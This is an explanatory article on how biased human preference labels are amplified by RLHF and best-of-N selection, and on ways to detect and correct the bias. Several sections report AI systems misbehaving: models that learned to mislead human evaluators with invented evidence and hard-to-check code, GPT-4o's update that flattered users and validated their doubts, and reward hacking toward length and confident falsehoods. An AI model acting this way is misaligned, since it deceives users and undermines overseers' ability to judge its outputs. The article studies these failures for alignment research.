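An error rate measured on preference pairs describes answers that a language model wrote before preference training, and training changes which answers the model writes. If raters overrate one recognisable kind of answer, the trained model produces more of it, and the raters make more mistakes even though they judge the same way as before.

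Suppose confident falsehoods like the long Great Wall answer make up 5% of the starting model's answers, the rest are correct, and raters prefer the falsehood 60% of the time when they see one of each. About one random pair in ten contains one of each, so raters wrongly choose a falsehood on about 6% of all pairs. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of falsehoods. With a penalty weight of β = 0.2, RLHF multiplies the odds of a falsehood by e^(0.41/0.2), or about 7.6, which raises their share from 5% to 29%. About four pairs in ten then contain one of each, and raters choose a falsehood over a correct answer on 24% of all pairs. At β = 0.1, three quarters of the model's answers would be false.

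Random flips don't have this effect, because they favour no particular kind of answer that training could make more common.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is the sum of an answer's quality and a bias, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50 above the mean.

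*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the rule that selection divides the gain in score between quality and error in proportion to their variances. Here the variances are equal, so the selected response is 1.25 above average in both quality and error. Selecting on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in quality | Gain in bias | Gain in quality without the bias |
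|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

A developer who looks only at the score sees twice the real improvement. This would be hard to predict from the average error rate. When two answers are drawn at random, the worse one has the higher score 25% of the time. For the two highest-scoring answers out of 16, this happens more than a third of the time, because their scores are close together and depend as much on bias as on quality.

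The best of 16 gains 1.53 in quality if quality and bias have a correlation of 0.5, as when longer answers tend to be more useful, but only 0.88 if the correlation is −0.5, as when a confident tone replaces necessary caveats.

### When more selection makes answers worse

When errors are normal and independent of quality, quality always rises, but more slowly than it should. With other kinds of error it can level off or fall. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the quality of the selected answer approaches the maximum as N grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, where extreme values are more common, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's t distribution, it eventually falls back to the average. Enormous normal errors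 are so improbable that a very high score must be due partly to quality. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a single huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar contrast, and shows that with power-law errors the score can become negatively correlated with the goal.

Errors whose spread differs between answers can do more harm than heavy-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors vary most among the worst answers, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N selection worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where quality fell, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

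*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the decline sets in. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-N first improves and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

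N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones. N* is then about 23, even though the right answer scores higher in 72% of pairs. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, N* is about 3,000. Wrong answers' scores could plausibly vary more because wrong answers range from obvious blunders to polished errors that fool most raters.

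Such declines in accuracy seem to be uncommon when N, the number of answers to choose from, is small. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, with N up to 32. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved writing code, where the worst reward model lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points compared with picking at random. The tests don't separate errors that came from raters from other reward-model errors.

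### From a lean in the labels to a change in behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the whole path from biased labels to a biased model. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For RLHF that reaches its optimum,

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to have larger exponential weights. When training pressure is weak, this reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can decide the outcome. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, there is little to amplify at first.

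The average reward gap in turn depends on the pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when their average log-odds of winning are positive. These log-odds can be negative even when agreeing answers win most votes. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and 2% of the time on the tenth, where the error is glaring. Agreeing answers then get 54% of the votes, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.02), so light training would make agreement slightly rarer.

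To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than its predecessor. The experiment supports the theory's account of the second stage, in which optimisation amplifies whatever the reward model favours. It doesn't establish that the reward models learned this preference from raters, because the team had no clean labels for comparison.

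Length is a second example. *A Long Way to Go* also tested a reward that depended only on length, and *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement in chat, so the measured improvement was largely a gain in length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training doubled the average answer of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (short pieces of text). A version that rescaled rewards to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the added length was evidently unnecessary for that score.

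### Can training make raters worse at judging?

In the examples so far, each kind of answer has a fixed chance of fooling raters. Training may also produce new answers that are harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks.

In the first task, a language model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which choice was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own tests if they wished. Both models had about 7 billion parameters. The evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

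The team used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
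|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its figures aren't a result of the questions becoming harder. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they hadn't become careless.

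The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so the student evaluators relied on the tests they wrote. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less.

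These evaluators judged single answers, but the last column is still a flip rate. On the reading task the rate exceeded one half, so most raters would probably have approved at least some of the wrong answers. A developer who had estimated the transition matrix before training would have corrected for rates that no longer applied.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) presents the main challenge to these results. It finds that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so the reward could measure only how plausible an argument sounded, and the model being trained could hardly learn to be right. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

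Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment using the Chatbot Arena reward and a newer model that reasoned step by step, and they gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original paper's first author defended withholding the passage from the reward models by pointing to earlier work in which human judges didn't see the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

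Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become more convincing. The original measurements of human error remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But in that training, models could almost never be right and were rewarded for sounding right. Those conditions may resemble cases where a rater can't check a claim, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF, where a model can often earn a higher reward by being correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

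### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

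The GPT-4o episode is the best-known case of a deployed model drifting towards what users like to hear, but it doesn't isolate rater error as the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an "early assessment". It didn't publish an experiment without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, or figures for how much each change contributed. The signal also came from users rating single answers in their own conversations, whereas paid raters usually compare two answers to someone else's prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models, because that person is more likely to share a mistaken belief expressed in it. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it.

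OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. If users reward flattery, a trial that measures their approval will count more flattery as an improvement. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

### Regularisation, fresh labels and ensembles

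The usual safeguard in RLHF is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the example with equal quality and bias, optimal training with penalty weight β raises both by 1/β. Doubling the penalty halves the improvement in quality as well as the increase in bias, because the penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't change the direction.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail altogether when reward errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward by occasionally producing answers whose reward is far too high. Because these answers are rare, the model stays very close to the starting model and incurs almost no penalty, and its average quality need not improve. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.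 The scores that one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 ordinary answers looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, and give an example in which normally distributed errors occur only among middling answers, so selecting for high reward yields answers of only average quality.

Fresh labels help with mistakes that the reward model makes on unfamiliar answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. Heavy optimisation drove the true reward below zero in the first round, but the reward stayed positive by the fourth. Results were best when the reward model learned from the labels of all rounds and the language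 model restarted from its original state each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

However, Wolf and colleagues took their labels from a larger reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Each round therefore supplied correct judgements of whatever the language model had learned to exploit. Human raters who prefer confident falsehoods would keep voting for them, and the retrained reward model would learn the preference again from more examples.

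An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so an answer has to score well with more than one of them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward, but fail when all the members make similar errors. Reward models trained on the same labels, such as the ten in *Secrets of RLHF*, all learn the raters' biases and differ only in their own errors.

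Averaging the scores of several reward models can increase selection for a bias they share. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the shared bias a variance of 0.5 and each model's own errors a variance of 0.5. With one reward model, the best of 16 answers gains 1.25 in quality and 0.62 in shared bias. Averaging a very large number of models removes their own errors, and the gains become 1.44 and 0.72. The chosen answers are both better and more biased because the models' own errors no longer affect the choice. Using the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help if every model overrates the same falsehood.

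A developer who knows the bias can penalise it directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of each agreeing answer, just large enough to equalise the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting answers. They did not test this correction in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse the belief in ways the detector misses, for example by quoting only the evidence in its favour. It may also start exploiting a different bias, a problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes to correcting one bias at a time.

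## What extra evidence can separate rater error from real preference?

Labels alone don't show how much of the raters' liking for long or confident answers is a mistake, so a developer needs other evidence to correct the bias. The developer can have someone check a sample of the answers, use regression to subtract the effect of style, train the reward model on edited answers so that it learns to ignore style, or give raters tools that help them judge more accurately. Only checking measures flip rates directly. Regression and editing cost less, but the developer has to decide beforehand which features have no value.

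### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, someone with more time, knowledge or tools than the original raters judges a random sample of pairs again, without seeing the first label. The share of labels that contradict the auditor's verdict estimates the flip rate. The usual formula for a proportion gives the number of pairs required:

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / m²

Here f is the expected flip rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a flip rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 pairs, almost regardless of dataset size. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

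An average flip rate can hide pairs that most raters get wrong. Suppose a developer sorts pairs into five levels of length gap and four levels of difficulty. With 246 pairs in each of the 20 combinations, the audit needs about 4,900 pairs, or more than 800 hours at ten minutes a pair. Directional error raises the number because each combination then has two flip rates. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, only the other 30% show how often raters wrongly choose it, and finding 246 of those means auditing about 820 pairs. A rougher estimate is often enough. Distinguishing a flip rate of 60% from 50% requires a margin of ten points, which takes about 93 pairs.

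The developer can audit suspicious pairs more heavily if it weights the results to account for each pair's chance of selection. But auditing only pairs where raters disagree or a reward model contradicts the label would miss most shared mistakes, because those produce agreement. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Those who used expert "gold" labels warned that an unrepresentative set of these labels will systematically miss problems. Most of the ten said cost or time kept them from using experts regularly.

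An auditor should also record why a label seems wrong. Harvey and colleagues use "error" only when the annotator didn't follow the instructions, for instance because of fatigue or reliance on keywords. They treat labels separately when the instructions leave the answer open, the item contains too little information, or the judgement depends on personal values. If the instructions don't mention brevity, an expert who prefers the short answer about necklaces and a rater who prefers the long one may both have followed them. Counting the rater's label as a flip would then inflate the error rate, and clearer instructions would help more than a correction for noise.

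The auditor's own mistakes also distort the estimate of rater error. If raters err on 20% of pairs and the auditor errs independently on 5%, they disagree on 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 23%. This distortion is small, and a developer who knows the auditor's error rate can correct for it. Shared errors are worse because they don't appear as disagreements. If the auditor makes half of the raters' mistakes and no others, the audit finds a flip rate of 10% instead of 20%, and a larger sample makes this estimate more precise without correcting it.

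Experts can share such errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and report "a concerning bias" in the evaluations. The lawyers who mostly chose the longer legal document, even when it was meant to be the worse one, were also experts. An audit therefore needs a different method of judging as well as different judges. Looking up each claim or running the code can expose a mistake that a second reading would repeat. These checks also produce the clean labels that CleanRM needs for training.

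### Subtracting style by regression

Regression needs no new labels. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The judge liked length so much that telling one model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. To remove this effect, they fitted

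P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The coefficient φ measures how much length matters, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The instruction term allows for some requests being harder than others. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the same change of instructions moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that the voters were right, and Dubois and colleagues say the votes are probably biased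 too.

LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, extended the idea to those votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added four style features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's general strength because the length gap between the same two models varies from prompt to prompt.

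Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the largest formatting effect, for lists, was 0.031. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same method to French votes from compar:IA.

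All of this assumes that style has no value of its own. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer. A 60% win rate is a log-odds of 0.41, and subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, or a win rate of 54%. That is the fairer figure if the extra text is padding. But if the extra text consists of steps that users needed, the correction penalises A for being useful. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

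The estimated size of a style effect also depends on which other variables are in the regression. The coefficient for lists was 0.031 with length included and 0.111 without it, so neither number measures a fixed amount of bias towards lists.

Tone raises the same difficulty. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emojis and emotional tone to the controls. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask the chatbot to "roast" them. If so, subtracting the effect of tone would penalize an answer for doing what the user asked. Subtracting the effect of response speed would be safer, because arriving sooner doesn't make a reply's text any better.

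A regression can also attribute the effect of poor quality to short length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalising large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

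Treating length as pure bias can also harm a reward model. As a comparison, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gave less weight to training pairs whose chosen answer was longer and more weight to those whose rejected answer was longer. Accuracy rose on a hard set designed to test resistance to style, but fell by 9.4 percentage points on RewardBench 2. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on length alone, lowered accuracy there by only 1.5 points. The paper set the overall size of the length-based weights to match that method's, so a carefully tuned length correction might have done less damage.

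Correcting a reward for length can push training towards other faults. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to maximize a reward minus a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels. The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true rewards, so the developer has to examine the answers the model writes after training.

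### Training on controlled edits

An edit can distinguish padding from useful detail, which a word count can't. Suppose someone lengthens an answer without adding information and labels the two versions a tie. With Δ as the difference between their rewards, the loss for a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest when Δ is zero, so the reward model learns to give padding no credit. An answer that is longer because it contains another relevant fact can still get a higher reward. The developer must still decide that the edited feature is worthless, but only for one particular change rather than for every difference in length.

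Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited answers to vary their length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer and then rewrite the result without that feature, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature, and reward models contradicted the human majority 39.4% of the time on average.

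To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs and rewrote the rejected answer to add an unwanted feature, but left the preferred answer unchanged. Fine-tuning on these pairs cut the models' average disagreement with people to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either feature more than people did. That explanation is likely, because the added feature always appears in the rejected answer, so a model can learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it.

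Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the edits did little general harm. But the target was the majority choice of three raters, so if most people believe a confidently stated falsehood, a model that agrees with them counts as well calibrated.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) edit the quality of answers instead of their style. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and write versions of an answer that are better or worse in one of them. Crome trains the reward model to prefer the better version. It also pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. This discourages the reward model from rewarding style alone, without requiring the developer to list the misleading features.

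With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method that also adds training pairs and 81.2% for ordinary training. Crome did better than both on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave an answer's meaning unchanged. But in the Bradley–Terry version, Crome was less accurate than the earlier method on difficult chat comparisons, at 65.8% compared with 69.2%.

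Srivastava and colleagues avoided relying on simple paraphrases because rewriting the style can accidentally change the content. Their edits carry a different risk because they depend on the language model's standard of quality and its factual knowledge. If the model has learned the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, its "improved" answer may repeat it.

Other methods use edited or planted text to find a bias inside the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares long and short versions of correct answers, finds a direction in the model's internal representation that separates them, and reduces that direction's influence. This weakened an older reward model's preference for long answers without lowering its accuracy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in training data and used a causal reward model so that the trained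 model used the phrase less often. However, a fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than a persuasive tone.

### Giving raters better information

Raters may also judge better when given information they lacked. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on a simpler task than comparing answers. Raters decided whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the team scored their decisions against labels from high-quality human raters. On 1,918 sentences, raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7%.

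The fact-checker had low confidence in 280 of its verdicts, and only 60.5% of those were correct. The team showed different groups of raters different parts of its output for these sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without assistance |

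Quoted evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained more when it was right but tended to follow its mistakes. Overall, they did not do significantly better than unassisted raters. A loss of about 23 points on 39.5% of sentences would cancel a 15-point gain on the other 60.5%. Showing raters two opposing arguments neither helped nor misled them.

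Evidence also helped less as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate.

Other experiments found a better balance between the help and harm from AI assistance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), legal reviewers caught most of an assistant's mistakes but followed some, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.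 The results for written critiques are mixed. Jain and colleagues cite research in which CriticGPT, a model that criticises answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with the model did not outperform the model alone.

Giving raters more time is the simplest way to help them, but it works only if they use that time to check something. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment used all the time they had and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

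A developer could look for rater error by randomly assigning raters to judge the same pairs with or without evidence quoted by an assistant. If the share choosing the long Great Wall answer fell from 60% to 15% with the evidence, the most likely explanation would be that many of the unassisted raters were wrong. The choice between a long and a short answer about necklaces should hardly change, because it doesn't depend on a fact the raters had missed. Misleading evidence could also cause a large shift, so the test needs some pairs with known answers, including pairs on which the assistant is wrong. Raters who follow the same assistant also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

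### Which evidence would catch the Great Wall error?

Suppose the false answer in the Great Wall pair, which 60% of raters choose, is one standard deviation longer than the correct one by LMSYS's measure:

| Source of evidence | Effect on this pair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with fact-checking | Finds the error | Covers only the pairs in the sample |
| Expert opinion without checking | Finds the error if the expert knows the fact | The expert may share the misconception |
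| Length regression | Lowers the false answer's share from 60% to 54% | Also marks down useful detail |
| Edits that add padding | Remove credit for length | Leave any credit for a confident tone |
| Edits that correct or add false claims | Teach the reward model to prefer the correct claim | The editing model must know the fact |
| Raters with quoted evidence | Probably turn the majority around | Depends on good evidence and on raters reading it |

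Even a fact-checking audit could miss this kind of error. If pairs like this make up 1% of the data, a random sample of 246 pairs contains two or three on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. The developer would have to suspect long, confident answers and sample more of them to estimate how often they mislead raters.

Doubling the length correction would lower the false answer's share to 48%, just enough to reverse the majority. But it would do the same to the long answer about necklaces if that answer also had 60% of the votes and the same length advantage, because the regression uses only votes and lengths. A fact-checker would find no error in either answer about necklaces, and quoted evidence would give raters little reason to change their minds.
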